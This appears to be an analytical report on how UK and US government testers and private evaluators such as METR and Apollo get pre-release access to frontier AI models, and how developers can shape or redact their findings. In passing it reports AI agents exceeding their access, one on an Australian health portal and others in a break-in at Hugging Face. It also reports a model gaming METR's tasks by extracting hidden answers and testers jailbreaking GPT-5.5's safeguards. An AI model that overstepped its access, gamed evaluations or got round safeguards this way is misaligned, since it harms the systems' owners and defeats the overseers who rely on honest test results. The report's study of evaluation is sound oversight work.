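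Google DeepMind's memorandum, published in December 2025, is the only one that mentions access to models. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company is to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The parties also plan to exchange technical information on what the models can do, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. The memorandum lasts 36 months, so it should run until late 2028 unless ended early.

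The memorandum does not define "priority". It also offers British scientists "priority access" to research tools such as AlphaGenome, which other people use as well, so the word need not mean access before release. A company could argue that it had kept its promise if it gave the institute a model on the morning of the launch. The memorandum sets no deadline for testing and does not say who may see or publish the results. Its only clause on handling data concerns privacy law.

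In Google DeepMind's own account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote that the company had worked with the institute to test its most capable models since November 2023, and that the wider partnership would include joint reports and publications. Co-authors normally have to agree on a text before it is published, so in practice each has a right of approval. That is ordinary in joint research, and the topics Isaac and Larter listed, such as monitoring how a model reasons, were not product tests. But a reader would need to know what kind of document a "joint report" was before treating it as an independent finding.

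All three memoranda are voluntary and "not legally binding". English courts generally respect such wording, as the House of Lords did in *Rose and Frank Co v J R Crompton & Bros* (1925), so Google DeepMind could withdraw priority access without breaking a contract. The memoranda are also "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so signing them does not alter any contract the parties have or later make. Lawyers often include that phrase as a precaution, so it does not prove that such contracts exist.

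The evidence for separate testing agreements is stronger. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported in April that the institute had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models. Terms on confidentiality and developer review are presumably in those agreements, or in nondisclosure agreements signed alongside them.

No British memorandum with a developer seems to have become public in 2026. The UK signed one with Australia in May, but the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes cooperation between governments, such as sharing information on new AI capabilities and on good testing practice. Under the 2024 memorandum between the British and American institutes, the two similarly agreed to share information and exchange staff,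 according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. None of the company memoranda covers whether a developer can object to the institute passing its results to another government.

The three company memoranda also show that the government had several interests in these companies. The department that housed the testers was discussing a "Gemini for Government" offer with Google, AI tools for public services with Anthropic, and data-centre investment with OpenAI. All three memoranda state that they do not affect future procurement, and Google's adds that neither side intends to create an organisational conflict of interest in that procurement. No comparable clause protects the testing. There is no public evidence that commercial plans have changed a finding, but officials who wanted the investment had a reason to prefer a mild report.

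Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* noted that DSIT no longer exists. The Google memorandum names the Secretary of State "acting on behalf of the Crown", so a successor department presumably takes over the memorandum.

### What the institute has said about working with developers

In its account of its early evaluations, the AI Security Institute describes independence mainly as freedom from conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to test. It says less about independence in publishing. It does not say what happens if the company disputes the results it receives before release, or whether the company must consent before anyone else can read them.

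The institute is more specific about protecting its tests. It wants "non-logging guarantees", promises that the developer will not record what the testers type into its model. Without them, a developer hosting the test could collect the questions and train on them, or learn from them which weapons and attack methods worry the government. The institute was still working out how much of its method to share so that developers would trust the results.

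People other than the developer also check the institute's drafts. Research directors and external advisers give feedback on the drafts that staff write before the model arrives. They have no stake in the score and can catch a badly designed test or an overstated headline, but they can't know, as the developer might, that the version tested had a faulty setting.

The institute also uses the company's internal results for calibration. If its own scores are lower, it will probably suspect that it hasn't drawn out the model's full abilities, and it will test again. It has less reason to test again when the scores match, even if both sides have missed the same ability. The company's results can affect a finding before there is a draft for the company to comment on.

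In September 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. At the same time, both companies published their own accounts of this work and of similar work with CAISI. This access improves the tests, but it also gives the testers more confidential material, so a company can reasonably ask them to remove more passages from their reports.

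### What British disclosure law protects

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone request recorded information from a public authority, which normally has 20 working days to answer. The Act covers government departments, so it covers the institute's records. Two of its exemptions are the most relevant to business information.

Section 41 exempts information that an authority obtained from someone else if that person could successfully sue for breach of confidence over its disclosure. Courts usually ask whether the information was confidential in nature, whether the recipient had a duty to keep it secret, and whether disclosure would harm the owner. The exemption is "absolute", so the authority does not apply the Act's usual public-interest test. Public interest is still a defence to a claim for breach of confidence, but the starting assumption favours secrecy.

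Section 41 might not protect the testing agreements themselves. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), a tribunal ordered the disclosure of the council's agreement with the airline Ryanair. It held that the council had not "obtained" the concluded contract from Ryanair, because the two had made it together. By the same reasoning, the institute's agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic would fall outside section 41, apart from any technical secrets written into it. A company's description of its safeguards would fit the section easily, but a score that the institute measured itself would not.

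Section 43 covers trade secrets and any information whose release would, or would be likely to, harm someone's commercial interests. The exemption is "qualified", so the authority must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. Officials should normally ask the company for its views, but the company has no veto. The Derry tribunal refused to speculate about harm to Ryanair without evidence from the airline. A developer that wanted a score withheld would need to explain how publication would harm it commercially, which is easier before a launch than a year afterwards.

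On paper, this rule is more generous to the requester than the American one, which since 2019 has not required proof of substantial competitive harm. British officials also face less personal legal risk, because the UK has no general equivalent of the US Trade Secrets Act. An official who revealed a company's secret could lose their job, and the company could sue, but the official would normally be prosecuted only if the disclosure also, for example, damaged national security or helped a foreign power.

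Other exemptions could still block a request. Section 24 protects national security, and section 23 gives absolute protection to information that came from or relates to security bodies such as the intelligence agency GCHQ. If GCHQ staff helped with a cyber test, the department might be able to withhold the relevant parts of the report without weighing the public interest. Section 22A can protect unfinished research that the authority intends to publish.

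No published ruling seems to have applied these exemptions to UK AISI's testing agreements or unreleased findings. The Derry decision is a useful guide, but it does not bind later tribunals. A requester who is refused could complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure, and either side could then appeal to a tribunal.

### US and UK terms compared

In the table, "text" marks the wording of a published agreement, order or policy. "Official statement" marks a description by a public body, and "press report" marks a description by journalists. "Unknown" means that no public source appears to describe the term. The US column covers CAISI's agreements except where the White House scheme is mentioned.

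| Term | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Press report: the 2024 memoranda were not binding. Unknown: the 2026 versions | Text: the company memoranda are not binding. Unknown: the testing agreements |
| Access before release | Official statement: major new models, before and after release | Press report: yes, under voluntary agreements. Text: "priority" access for Google DeepMind's models, with no date |
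| Models with fewer safeguards | Official statement: developers frequently supply them | Official statement: the institute asks for them |
| Access window | Unknown. Text: up to 30 days in the White House scheme | Unknown |
| Confidentiality | Unknown. Text: the White House scheme requires nondisclosure terms | Text: the policy restricts publication of proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Unknown: contract terms |
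| Results shown to the developer | Official statement: the 2024 agreements provided for feedback on safety improvements | Official statement: the institute wants to report back before release |
| Developer's power to change or block a finding | Unknown | Unknown |
| Publication | Official statement: the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency. Unknown: the 2026 versions | Text: a selected part of the results |
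| Sharing between the two governments | Official statement: joint tests and information-sharing | Official statement: joint tests and information-sharing |

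## How long do testers have the model, and how much of that is left for comment?

Governments and developers rarely disclose how many days a test lasted. They tend to mention "a limited period" of access, so outsiders have to estimate its length from release and publication dates, which don't show how the testers divided their time between running experiments and hearing from the company.

### Access periods in past tests

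The US and UK institutes tested two models together before release in 2024. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A copy of the institutes' overview on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives the release date as 22 October 2024 and describes the access only as limited. The file name of the full report ends in "Nov-19", which suggests it was published about four weeks after release.

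The second was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the access in the same words. The AI Security Institute's post on the results is dated 18 December, 13 days after release. The institutes gave both companies their findings before release, so the delays in publication affected only the public.

Later tests are no better documented. UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The six hours cover only the development of the jailbreak, so they don't show how long the institute had the model. UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's September 2026 release, according to a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to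 a parliamentary committee, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

On 1 December 2026, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, the institute published results for that model and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. TRT Haber's Turkish article *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported OpenAI's statement that the testers had used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the institute had tested both models with their safeguards disabled.

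OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanied the model, says the company previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the US government before launch. The preview could have been a briefing, a demonstration or full access for testing.

The table collects these cases, again marking unpublished details as "unknown".

| Model | Tester | Days of access | Version tested | Source |
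|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (October 2024) | US and UK institutes | Unknown; "limited" | Pre-release; exact version unknown | Longterm Wiki |
| o1 (December 2024) | US and UK institutes | Unknown; "limited" | Pre-release; exact version unknown | NIST |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | UK AISI | Unknown | Safeguards as they stood before OpenAI's last updates | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | US government | Unknown; may have been only a preview | Unknown | OpenAI |
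| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | UK AISI | None before the September dispute | None | Mint |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | UK AISI | Unknown | Safeguards disabled in the December results | Mint, Help Net Security |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | UK AISI | Unknown | Pre-release, safeguards disabled | TRT Haber, Help Net Security |

The best-known complaints about short testing come from people outside government. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and some outside groups only days to check its newest models, compared with months in the past. That same month METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, suggested that it had relatively little time with OpenAI's o3, according to Nana Bianca's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Government testers may have had more time or less, but they depend on the same launch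 schedule, and a company that cuts its own staff's testing time to launch sooner has no obvious reason to wait for a government.

### The 30-day window in the executive order

Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued in June 2026, is the only public American text that specifies a period of access. Under the order, developers would be able to give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before they plan to release a model to "other trusted partners".

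"Up to" makes 30 days a maximum. The order sets no minimum, so a company that handed over its model two days before the deadline would still comply with the wording. The unpublished framework may set a minimum.

The testing window closes at the planned release to trusted partners, which can come well before the public release. NHPR and other outlets described it as running up to the public release, a simplification that changes the dates. Suppose a company plans to give the model to selected banks and software firms on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October. By the press's description, the window would open no earlier than 1 September. Under the order, it can open on 2 August and closes on 1 September.

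Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm's note to clients, reads the order the same way and concludes that the practical delay before public release can be longer than 30 days. GPT-5.6 followed this pattern. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. It planned to keep testing during that phase. A government tester could also use those extra weeks if the company let it keep the model, but the order doesn't provide for this.

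The 30-day window applies only to models that pass the classified threshold, so officials may need access to a model before the window begins, or they may have to spend part of it finding out whether the model qualifies. The wording also refers to when developers "plan" to release. If a company brings its launch forward by a week, the testers presumably lose that week, and the order gives them no way to get it back.

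NHPR reported that an earlier draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days, and that the final order cut this to 30. President Trump declined to sign the earlier draft in May because he worried that it would weaken America's lead over China. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* described the same draft as requiring a mandatory 90-day review, a much stronger rule than a voluntary review of up to 90 days. The government is still withholding its draft of 24 May, so we can't use that text to check which description is right.

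Neither the order nor anything published about the framework reserves part of the 30 days for the developer's comments. The Next Web argued in August that the classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and preview window together amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. A company can probably raise objections in private, but how long it has for this is unknown.

### A worked timetable

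The following numbers are invented. They show how many calendar days each of five consecutive stages takes in a 30-day and a 7-day window.

| Stage | 30-day window, 5 days for comment | 7-day window, 1 day for comment | 7-day window, 5 days for comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Testing | 15 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Writing | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Developer comment | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Correction | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
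| Total | 30 | 7 | 7 |

A fixed five-day comment period takes up 17% of the long window and 71% of the short one. Testers have half of the long window for experiments, but in the short window they have twelve hours for experiments, six to write up the results and six to make corrections. If the contract promised five working days, the comment period would span a weekend and take up the whole short window.

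In UK AISI's December results, two models' median times on one task were longer than those twelve hours. The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and asked each model to take control of its research section. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security. Testers can collect many attempts quickly by running copies of a model at once, but this doesn't make any single attempt finish sooner.

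The same limit applies to corrections. Suppose the developer says on the last day of its comment period that the model was set up badly, and the testers can check this only by rerunning the test. A 42.6-hour run just fits into the two days that the long window allows for correction. The short window allows six hours, so the testers would have to accept the developer's claim unchecked, keep a result they now doubt, or drop the finding. Without time to check the comment, they could weaken a sound finding as easily as correct a bad one.

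UK AISI disclosed one such mistake in Zero Energy, where a misconfigured router let the model reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. A developer that saw this fault in a draft could fairly ask for a new run, because it made the model look more capable than it would have on the intended network.

The stages can overlap more in real timetables than in the invented one. UK AISI writes much of its report before the model arrives, which shortens the writing stage, and it talks to the developer during testing. If the developer reads partial results while the experiments continue, a five-day comment period takes less time away from testing. But the developer would then be commenting on results that could still change, and it would learn early which tests were going badly for it.

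One day is also very little time for the developer. Engineers have to find the relevant logs, and lawyers and security staff will probably want to read the draft. A company that gets a day may send only its most obvious objections or ask for a delay. Neither side has enough time in a seven-day window, and the company usually chose that window.

### Results that arrive after release

A finding is most useful before release, when the developer can still add a safeguard, limit who gets the model or postpone the launch. Making such changes is much harder once customers have built products on the model and competitors have responded. The developer can still fix a weakness in a model that runs on its own servers, but attackers may already have exploited the weakness. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't take them back.

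Late results also change why a company comments. Before launch, a company that disagrees with a finding can often fix the problem and ask the testers to look again, so both sides gain from getting it right. After launch, the finding is a criticism of a product on sale, so the company has more reason to dispute the wording. Its staff may also have moved on to the next model, which makes them less likely to look closely at the evidence.

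Publishing after release does less damage if the developer received the findings in time, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2024, but the public still had to decide whether to use each model before seeing the testers' results. Late publication does let outsiders compare the report with the product, and the developer can no longer object that the report reveals an unreleased model. Late results can also help people other than the developer. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to review their risk assessments, which was useful advice whether or not GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale.

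The Prime Minister saw those results a day before the public did, ahead of his Monday statement on AI, according to TRT Haber. By then, OpenAI's model had been available for about two weeks. Nobody has published the testing dates, so the testers may have finished well before the launch or still been running experiments after it.

Some risks appear before any testing window opens. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned in October that risks were now emerging during development itself. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reported that in June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government health portal. A test in the last month before release can show that a model is able to break into systems, but it can't prevent a break-in during training or the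 company's own testing.

### When the released model differs from the one tested

Developers usually keep changing a model until they release it. OpenAI's system card for o1 lists results for both a "near-final" version and the version released on 5 December, and notes that the company improved how well the model followed instructions and formatting rules in between. Even a small improvement of this kind could raise scores on hacking exercises and other long tasks, which depend on following instructions exactly.

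How far an old finding still applies depends on what it is about. If testers find that a model can write working attack code, a few more weeks of development are unlikely to remove that ability. A finding about safeguards can go out of date much faster, because the developer can change a filter overnight. The Decoder reported that OpenAI made several updates after UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, but that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Readers therefore had only the company's assurance that it was better than the version that failed.

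The developer comment "You tested an old version" is particularly hard to answer. It is factual and often true, and testers can respond only if they get the new version and enough time to repeat the test. Otherwise, they can add a sentence saying which version they tested, and the company can tell customers that it has fixed the problem. A company could deliberately keep updating its safeguards until launch so that no finding ever described the current version, but from outside this would look the same as fixing faults as it learned of them.

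A difference between versions can also be deliberate. UK AISI tested the two Astra models without safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests and that wider access required extra checks. Both accounts can be accurate, because the institute measured what an attacker would have after getting past the protections, while OpenAI described how hard it is to get past them. A reader who saw only OpenAI's reply might wrongly think it disproved the finding.

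Freezing the model at the start of the window would remove much of this problem, but the developer would have to postpone its last improvements or the launch, and a longer window would make the delay more expensive. Developers may therefore prefer to give testers either a long time with an early version or a few days with the final one.

### The US-first request of September 2026

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI, and that people in Britain feared the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models. Anthropic said the model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint. De Zoete acknowledged the gap in access in his letter to Parliament, but added that the institute still had early access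 to some of the world's most capable models.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to Mint's summary, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

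The American official explained that the government wanted to make US systems secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The argument has some merit, because a model that finds new weaknesses in software is dangerous to anyone who hasn't yet repaired theirs, and every extra organisation that holds it is another target for thieves. But the same argument supports giving the British early access, since their systems often run the same software. Testing in a government laboratory is also much less risky than a commercial release.

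The British government avoided criticising the request. Its officials played down the effect, and a statement said the institute was continuing to work closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond.

It is less certain that the request explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* said the request led to the withholding, but Anthropic's reported explanation mentioned only who could use the model. The US government had also imposed export controls on earlier Anthropic models that year, so the company had reason to be careful about giving a new one to foreigners even without a specific request.

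The request was for a delay, but a delay can use up the whole window. Suppose, as another invented example, that a company has a model ready 35 days before launch. If both governments test it at the same time, as they did in 2024, each can have up to 35 days. If US agencies take 30 days first, the British get five, about as long as the developer comment period in the table above. The company could postpone its launch, but the order doesn't call for postponement to accommodate a foreign tester.

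The White House's approach also resembles the sequence in its own scheme, where the government sees a model first and "other trusted partners" see it later. If officials regard UK AISI as one of those partners, its access would begin only when the 30-day window ended. This is an inference, since "trusted partners" is undefined, and the order describes early access for partners mainly as a way to protect critical infrastructure.

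On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and developers could again share models with the institute before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, noted that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded. LBC, citing the Telegraph, credited the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister.

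Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, counted 17 days before access was restored, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap in access began by 9 September, so it lasted at least 32 days. They concluded that the institute could no longer take privileged access for granted, and suggested that it do more work that doesn't depend on that access, such as helping British firms become trusted testers.

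Access has resumed for at least some companies. The evidence includes the October test of Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's statement in December that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. That statement is the clearest sign that OpenAI supplied a new model after the reversal. It is unclear whether Anthropic ever gave the institute Mythos 5.1.

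## What can a developer change in a draft finding?

No public text shows the clause, if one exists, that governs a developer's comments on a government tester's draft. The closest public evidence is an entry in the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The index lists UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, as outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the single rule it gives for both, they may publish independently after Anthropic has reviewed and possibly redacted the text. For OpenAI, it lists CAISI and UK AISI among nine testers, again with a single set of terms. The index relies partly on companies' survey answers, and a single entry could easily omit differences between the terms for government and private testers.

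Private evaluators who test the same companies' models provide better evidence. Some have published the terms they worked under, and a few have described what the developer asked them to change.

### One finding, edited in different ways

Suppose a tester's draft contains the invented sentence "The model completed 6 of 10 simulated attacks with its safeguards off." The table shows what the public might read after each of four forms of developer review. The last row shows a change of emphasis, which a developer can request under any of them.

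| Form of review | What the developer tells the tester | What the public reads |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The model completed 6 of 10 simulated attacks with its safeguards off. |
| Factual comment | In one successful attack, a faulty router let the model skip a step. | The model completed 5 of 9 simulated attacks with its safeguards off. |
| Redaction | Competitors could learn from the score. | The model completed [number removed] of 10 simulated attacks with its safeguards off. |
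| Right of reply | Please print our response. | The model completed 6 of 10 simulated attacks with its safeguards off. *Developer's response: the version on sale blocks these attacks.* |
| Approval right | We do not consent. | Nothing |
| Change of emphasis | Customers never receive this version. | In a laboratory setting that customers never encounter, the model completed 6 of 10 simulated attacks. |

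Factual comment works well here if the testers check the router, find the fault and drop that attack, which lowers the success rate from 60% (6 of 10) to 56% (5 of 9). But suppose a server crash also caused one of the four failed attacks, so that attack wasn't a fair test of the model. The developer has no reason to mention the crash. Testers who noticed both faults would drop both attacks and report 5 of 8, or 63%. The developer's accurate comment therefore lowered the rate when a full check would have raised it.

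The effect of a redaction depends on which detail is removed. Readers lose little if the testers remove the name of the software the model attacked. But if they remove the number of successful attacks, readers can't tell a model that succeeded once from one that succeeded nine times. The square brackets at least show that something is missing. If the testers had written "some simulated attacks" instead, readers wouldn't know that a figure had been removed. Some redactions would hurt the developer. If the testers removed "with its safeguards off" because the existence of that version is confidential, the product on sale would look more dangerous than it is.

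A change of emphasis is the hardest edit to judge, because every word can be true before and after it. Sometimes the developer is right to ask for one. If a model succeeds in 6 of 10 attacks, the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 26% to 88%. The developer could fairly object if the testers wrote that the model "usually" succeeds.

METR (2026) published a real finding of this kind in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. It published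 all three and called none of them robust. If a developer had persuaded METR to publish only one, the report would have misled readers without containing a false statement.

A developer with an approval right can obtain any of the other edits in the table. It will rarely need to refuse publication, because it can offer its consent in return for a vaguer number or a milder verb. The edited sentence would look to readers like the result of ordinary comment.

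### OpenAI's contracts and METR's GPT-5 report

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduced excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Under one of them, testers may publish research from their work only if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information without written permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI explained that it reviews texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the approval requirement covers the whole publication, and the excerpt doesn't limit it to those grounds.

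The definition of confidential information gives the company even more control. It includes OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and any work that the tester creates or discovers by using them. A score that testers measured themselves therefore counts as OpenAI's confidential information. A model stops being non-public once OpenAI releases it to the general public, so many findings should lose this protection at launch. But the definition also covers individual versions of a model, and OpenAI doesn't sell the version without safeguards. Read literally, the clause would keep the invented finding confidential years after the model went on sale.

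Another, more generous excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if their results come from a version that anyone can use. It also ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative and did not say which testers they applied to. One excerpt also makes the agreement's terms confidential, which helps explain why outsiders had seen so few of these contracts.

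OpenAI named METR's report on GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025, as an example of work it had reviewed in this way. Lucas Sato of METR later said that the redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist" (apparently OpenAI's statements to METR about the model), some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said they did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. He thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

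According to METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI's "comms and legal team" had to review and approve the text. The two sides informally understood that the review was for confidentiality and intellectual property, and METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of it. METR could also freely publish anything that relied only on information that was public by then. But it warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

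OpenAI had a formal approval right but, by METR's account, used it only for redaction. METR is one of the two parties and depends on developers for access, but it accepts no payment for this work, and it volunteered the fact that most weakens its own report. The informal understanding is the weak point of the arrangement. It held for a report that was fairly reassuring about the model, but there is no public example of METR trying to publish something that OpenAI badly wanted to keep quiet.

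Developers have the most control over findings that appear in their own documents. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI shows evaluators its summaries of their work so that they can confirm the facts, but has the final say on what goes into its system cards. Google DeepMind went further with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outside groups chose their own methods and handed over their analyses and raw data, and the company's staff then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. A developer could have similar control over a government's finding if it reaches the public only as a few sentences in a system card.

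### The report on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, then investigated on site. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. Redwood Research disclosed that OpenAI also gave other feedback, and that the researchers responded by making corrections and editing the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone".

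That is a wider set of changes than METR had accepted in June, when it did not change the tone of its GPT-5.6 Sol post. Some of the edits may have improved the report by making it clearer, and OpenAI's staff knew the incident better than visitors could. But structure and emphasis determine what a journalist or a minister reads first, and without the earlier draft, outsiders cannot tell whether the edits moved a serious point from the opening to page ten.

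In October Reuters reported that METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, the editing had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also acknowledged that they had not wanted to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

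OpenAI also influenced the report before there was a draft. The investigation began as a two-day visit and grew to six days over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts of the agents' activity only on the last visit. If they had not noticed the gaps, they would have based their findings on partial evidence, even if OpenAI had requested no edits. OpenAI did not let the researchers review its own account of the attack before publishing it, though the account drew partly on their work.

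METR has handled revisions more openly elsewhere. METR (2026) published both the original and an updated version of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with an appendix on the differences between them. The original concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anyone can compare the two versions, which isn't possible when only the final one is published.

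### The October 2026 negotiations

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let "embedded" outside evaluators work inside the company, with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people familiar with the talks then told Reuters that both companies had been seeking significant control over what the evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October they wanted strict editorial control. One of the sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

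The companies said they worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. Two of the measures under discussion would protect secrets without changing a report's text. Company employees could watch the evaluators at work, though staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague. An evaluator embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. Evaluators also take their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may discuss an unreleased model, and they use a codename for it.

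Reuters also saw a contract between an AI company and an evaluator that can stop the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Its wording is similar to the excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025. Such clauses are normal between technology companies and their suppliers, but they matter more here because the evaluator's job is to inform the public about the company.

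Anthropic replied that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it.

A firm that has never handled a frontier model is more likely to misread a result or accidentally reveal a secret, which is a reason to treat newcomers differently. But letting the developer redact secrets and comment on factual errors would deal with both problems. A right to approve findings also covers the firm's conclusions, and it gives a new firm a reason to please Anthropic until Anthropic trusts it with better terms. Anthropic had already chosen its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned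 by the consultancy Accenture, but was still working out how Faculty would report its findings.

OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This seems to conflict with the 2025 excerpt that required written approval before any publication. OpenAI may have been describing new terms for embedded evaluators, or it may distinguish approving a publication from approving every line of it.

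Neither reply deals with the companies' power over future access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### Terms for four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. They would receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each had a different task and different terms.

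Apollo's terms are the most detailed. The blogger thezvi quoted them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo would spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports on whether its models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The 2025 excerpts contained neither protection, so these terms are an improvement, at least for Apollo.

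A separate rule covers what assessors hear from employees. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that staff saw the model complete 6 of 10 simulated attacks. Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the test logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule guards against publishing rumour as fact, but it can also keep a true statement from a well-placed employee out of the report if the company won't confirm it and no record survives.

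Transluce, which was to spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, could not publicly share results about internal-only models, however it worded them. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, was to report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it would publish some of what it learned. METR could set its own priorities, but only within one large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR had proposed. Limits on scope like this one determine in advance which findings testers can make.

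Critics thought the terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that nobody could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, added that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they may meet. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo by citing technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. According to thezvi, three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed thought the arrangement made it easy for the company to hide things.

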